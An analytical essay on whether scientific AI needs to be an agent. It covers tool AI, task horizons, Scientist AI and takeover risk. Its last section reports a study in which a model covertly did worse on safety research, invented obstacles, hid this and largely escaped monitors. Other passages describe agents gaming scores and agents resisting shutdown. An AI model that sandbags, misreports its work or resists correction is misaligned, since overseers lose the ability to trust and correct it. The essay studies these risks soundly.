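In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a critique of the Singularity Institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result and explains the calculation to the user, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes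 by distance and traffic and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky thought much more intelligent software could work the same way.

A tool for studying lake algae would rank ten possible experiments and explain the ranking, while an agent would start arranging an experiment, for example by booking a boat. If the tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why. People could let it collect some kinds of data by itself once they had seen that this was safe. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive its user, because it isn't instructed to bring about any outcome. Co-Scientist is close to this kind of tool, since it ranks hypotheses and leaves the experiments to scientists.

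Yudkowsky had argued that even a system that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide what to think about and which information to gather. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that ordinary software already runs such searches as a tool.

Yudkowsky's side has a more specific reply about explanations. A chess program can recommend a move, but its full reason is a search through more positions than any player could read. Similarly, a system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures a cancer, and biologists might be unable to verify the reasoning. Its designers could tell it to prefer explanations that people understand or accept, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on people, which would make explaining harder to distinguish from acting.

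Scientists can test a proposal without trusting the explanation for it, as they did with the leukaemia drugs Co-Scientist proposed. Testing helps when a proposal is merely wrong, but not when the experiment itself causes harm.

Karnofsky later gave the distinction less weight. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he explains that progress in reinforcement learning had made it seem more likely that agents are easier to build than tools. Deep learning had also made it harder to see how a program reaches its answers. He still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

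### Can people stand between the steps?

Nobody can plan every step of a long research project. If each experiment has three possible results and the project has 20 experiments, a complete plan would have to cover 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of results. Researchers look at each result and then decide what to do next.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents are more intelligent than tools, as well as faster, because a system that chooses its own data learns more from less of it. Suppose a biologist wants to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 32°C, above which a parasite of algae dies. Testing at every half degree takes 63 tests. Testing at 16°C, then at the middle of whichever half contains the answer, and so on, finds the same half-degree interval in six. In simple problems like this one, the number of tests grows in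 proportion to 1/ε under a fixed plan, where ε is the acceptable error, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) when each test depends on the last result. Real measurements are noisy, so the saving is usually smaller.

But a tool could recommend each of the six temperatures while a person ran the tests and reported the results. The example shows that research needs feedback, but not that the machine has to run the tests itself.

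The person slows the research down. Gwern points out that Amdahl's law limits how much faster any process can become if it has to wait for people. An hour of a biologist's thought matters little when the cells take days to grow, but it matters a great deal when an agent could run a dozen programs in that hour. The pressure to replace tools with agents is therefore likely to be strongest in research that runs entirely on computers, including research on AI.

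In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that a long project needs a single long-running agent. Research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as modelling a cell, developing a technique or comparing proposals, and no task requires competence in everything. A separate AI service could do each one within a fixed time and budget.

Drexler applies this to curing cancer. Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's concerns, had used this example to show how a superintelligent system with one broad goal might steal resources or kidnap human test subjects. Drexler replies that cancer research would be safer if it were divided into many tasks for many systems. People would oversee investment, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, as laws and institutions already require. Drexler also expects people to keep making the strategic decisions, because these seldom require superhuman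 speed and people can choose among good options that an AI has prepared.

The recent systems give this view some support. Robin and ScientistTwo both got useful results with fixed programs that hand separate tasks to separate agents. But a person or system also has to notice when the tasks no longer serve the project, which the agents in the shadow evaluations did badly. People have to follow the work closely to do this, while a coordinating system that does it starts to resemble the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

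Some original ideas also need only a short chain of steps. One example is Co-Scientist's hypothesis about bacterial DNA, where people did the long chain of steps in the laboratory. So the premise about long chains holds for most complete research projects, but not for every original contribution to one.

### What time horizons measure

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the best-known measure of how long a task an AI can handle. A model's horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model runs, so a model with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes.

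Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A working month of 174 hours is about 2.7 doublings from 27 hours, so models would reach it in about ten months if the trend continued.

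A 50% success rate is still low for a single task in a long project. If a project has ten such tasks and the agent gets one attempt at each, its probability of completing them all is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If it can tell when a task has failed and has up to four attempts at each, its probability of completing a given task rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and of completing all ten to about 52%. This assumes that attempts are independent, which is optimistic because the same weakness often causes the same failure again. Even so, the calculation shows how much a long project depends on recognising and recovering from failure.

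*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that abilities such as persistence and adaptability underlie success on long tasks. In preliminary results, scores on a simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on the software benchmark SWE-Bench. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the higher SWE-Bench scores.

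An agent can easily recognise failure when a program checks its answer, as in the tasks behind the 27-hour figure. METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do every research task that takes a person 27 hours.

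### A proof on the third day

In early November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions that a computer answers by reading parts of its input. For most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer them with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

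Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, not the system, had formulated the question more than a decade earlier and explained why it mattered. Even if the system had picked the conjecture from a list of open problems, it would have chosen among questions that people had already judged important. The exact statement of the conjecture also defined what would count as success. The system still had to find out which partial results were useful, but it never had to decide whether the goal was worth the effort.

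The proof is strong evidence that a system can do important original research without choosing its own goals. It doesn't count against the other premises, because three days of work on a hard problem may well involve many steps and considerable persistence.

It also answers part of the worry about explanations that nobody can check. Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, has certified the proof, so mathematicians don't have to trust the system that wrote it. Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also understood the proof. But no program can verify a proposed drug's safety in the same way.

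### Is getting past obstacles a form of wanting?

Soares and others on Yudkowsky's side of the dispute connect long tasks with wanting, which they define purely by behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever happens inside it. In this sense, a chess program wants checkmate. Long research then requires wanting almost by definition, because a system that abandoned its task at every obstacle would never finish.

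The more worrying claim is that the system may pursue goals its developers did not intend. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, and it did so through desires for food, warmth and company. People with those desires later invented contraception, which lets them have fewer children. Training could likewise produce a system that pursues a goal that only correlated with success during training.

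Critics reply that skill at reaching goals need not come with any particular goal. A language model that can work out how to cure a disease can usually also work out how to cause one. In most research agents, the goal is in the instructions, so people can change it by writing new ones. This makes an agent's goals much easier to control than an animal's.

This is a good description of a language model on its own, but the system of model, loop and instructions still steers towards an outcome. Developers also train models with reinforcement learning on longer and longer tasks, which could give the models tendencies that new instructions don't remove.

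The research agents of 2026 were unevenly persistent. The drift-detection agent in the shadow evaluations pursued a finished paper much more reliably than an answer to its question. Several of Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents raised their scores with tricks that did not solve the problem. Both cases fit the claim that a system can pursue a different target from the one people had in mind. But people had asked for the paper and defined the score, so neither case needs a hidden goal to explain it.

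### When does steering become dangerous?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason for thinking capable agents are dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent keeps running and gains more control over its surroundings. An agent could therefore resist being switched off even if nobody gave it that aim. While it was weaker than people, it would have reason to hide its intentions. Bengio and colleagues don't put a probability on this, but argue that catastrophic harm calls for precaution even when its likelihood is unknown.

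They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals, and what it is able to do. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but have no way to act on the world.

Drexler objects that a task with a fixed time and budget gives a system no reason to preserve itself or gather resources, since both would only hinder the work. An agent with 12 hours to write a paper on wetlands gains nothing by running after the 12 hours end. This is convincing as long as the system's goal ends with the task. But training might leave the system with a different goal, and even during a bounded task, a person who tries to stop the work is an obstacle. Drexler also accepts that advanced AI services would make it easier to build dangerous agents.

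### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose an AI with scientific ability but no agency. In their design, Scientist AI, a world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The answers are probabilities, so a user can see how uncertain the system is.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such probabilities are enough to design experiments. A standard way to do this is to calculate how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true:

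expected gain = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after the result

Suppose mild winters and fertiliser are equally likely explanations for a lake's early algal blooms. One experiment is to check a neighbouring lake that had the same winters but has no farm. If winters are the cause, that lake has a 90% chance of blooming early, and if fertiliser is the cause, a 10% chance. The uncertainty before the experiment is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Either result would make one theory 90% likely and leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. Checking the bloom date in the original lake again would gain nothing, because both theories predict an early bloom there. The system can recommend the first experiment without a goal for the lake.

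The design also has safeguards against hidden influence. A forecast can change what it predicts, as when a predicted election result affects how people vote, so Scientist AI could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make Scientist AI safer by bringing its answers closer to the correct probabilities, but they fear it would make agents less safe.

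Scientist AI's proponents admit that somebody could turn it into an agent by asking it how to reach a goal, acting on the answer, reporting the result and asking again. They discuss this as misuse, but a scientist would follow almost the same procedure on any long project. The main difference is that the scientist can reject a suggestion or change the question. Research would still require steering, but a person would do it.

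That protection depends on how carefully people check the tool's answers, and Gwern warns that users check less as they trust a tool more. Scientist AI is also still a research plan, so it provides no evidence yet on whether a system of this kind would match agents at original research.

### Long runs, free choice and lasting goals

How long a system runs and how freely it can choose its research question are separate properties. This dispute adds a third, which is whether the system's goals persist from one run to the next.

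| | Does the case for danger depend on it? | Does the case for tool AI rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| **Long runs** | Partly, because getting past many obstacles usually takes time | No, if the task has limits and people decide how to use the result |
| **Choosing the question** | No, because a system could pursue a goal that people set by harmful means | Yes, if the system also acts on its choice |
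| **Goals that persist between runs** | Yes, for scenarios in which a system hides its aims until later | Yes, because people could no longer redirect the system by giving it a new task |

The Aaronson-Ambainis proof came from a long run on a known question. Fujimura's agent chose its own questions but had only 12 hours to write each paper. Neither case shows a goal that carried over to another run, and neither needed one. A project that lasts for years needs some continuity, but people can provide it, as a professor does when one student takes over from another.

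Goals can persist between runs in two ways. An agent can leave notes for its next run, and people can read and edit those notes. Training can also give a model a tendency that reappears in every run, even though the model remembers nothing from earlier runs. Such a tendency is harder to detect because there is no record to inspect.

### Worse work on safety research

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a possible example of such a tendency. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as research to make AI more capable. The model did not disclose its worse performance, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

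Astra's poorer work on some tasks could be a case of a model's own preferences shaping research. The tasks were matched, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. The poorer work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. The gap grew during Astra's reinforcement learning, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

There are less dramatic explanations. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some safety research looks harmful, such as teaching a model to evade monitors. Astra may have applied this training too broadly and partly refused without saying so. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Reinforcement learning may also have accidentally rewarded giving up on similar work. Or the mention of safety may have made the model more cautious, so that it finished less,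 although caution doesn't explain why it invented obstacles. OpenAI has not found the exact cause.

The finding is good evidence that a tendency from training can affect research results without anyone asking for it. It is much weaker evidence of a long-range goal. A model can do poor work on tasks it has been trained to avoid without trying to hold back safety research. One way to distinguish the two would be to give Astra safety tasks that raise no ethical doubts. If its work improved, an aversion to certain content would be the more likely explanation.

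Even a model's simple aversion to one kind of work could influence a research agenda. Suppose a laboratory has the model test two ideas, one of which involves that work, and then drops the idea with the worse results. People would make the decision, but the model's poor work could determine the outcome. A tool that only ranked proposals could have the same effect if it had the same bias. The people in charge would need to distinguish bad ideas from good ones that the model had tested badly.
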